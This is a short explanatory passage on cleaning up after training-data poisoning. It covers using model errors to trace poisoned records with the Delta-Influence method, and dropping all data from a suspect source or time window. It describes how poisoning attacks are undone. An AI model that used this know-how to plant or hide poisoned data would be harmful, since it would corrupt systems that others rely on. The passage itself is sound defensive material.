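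The team can use the model's mistakes to look for more poisoned records. *Delta-Influence* (2024) estimates which training records are responsible for an attack, starting from as few as one input that the attack caused the model to get wrong. In its tests on image data, retraining without those records removed several kinds of poisoning.

If the team knows who sent the poisoned data or when it arrived, it can also delete everything from that source or period, including records it can't prove are bad. Leaving out all of a dishonest merchant's records removes the false sales that nobody recognised, along with some genuine ones. After a six-hour attack, a team that trains on 30 days of data can leave out all records from those six hours, which is less than 1% of the total.
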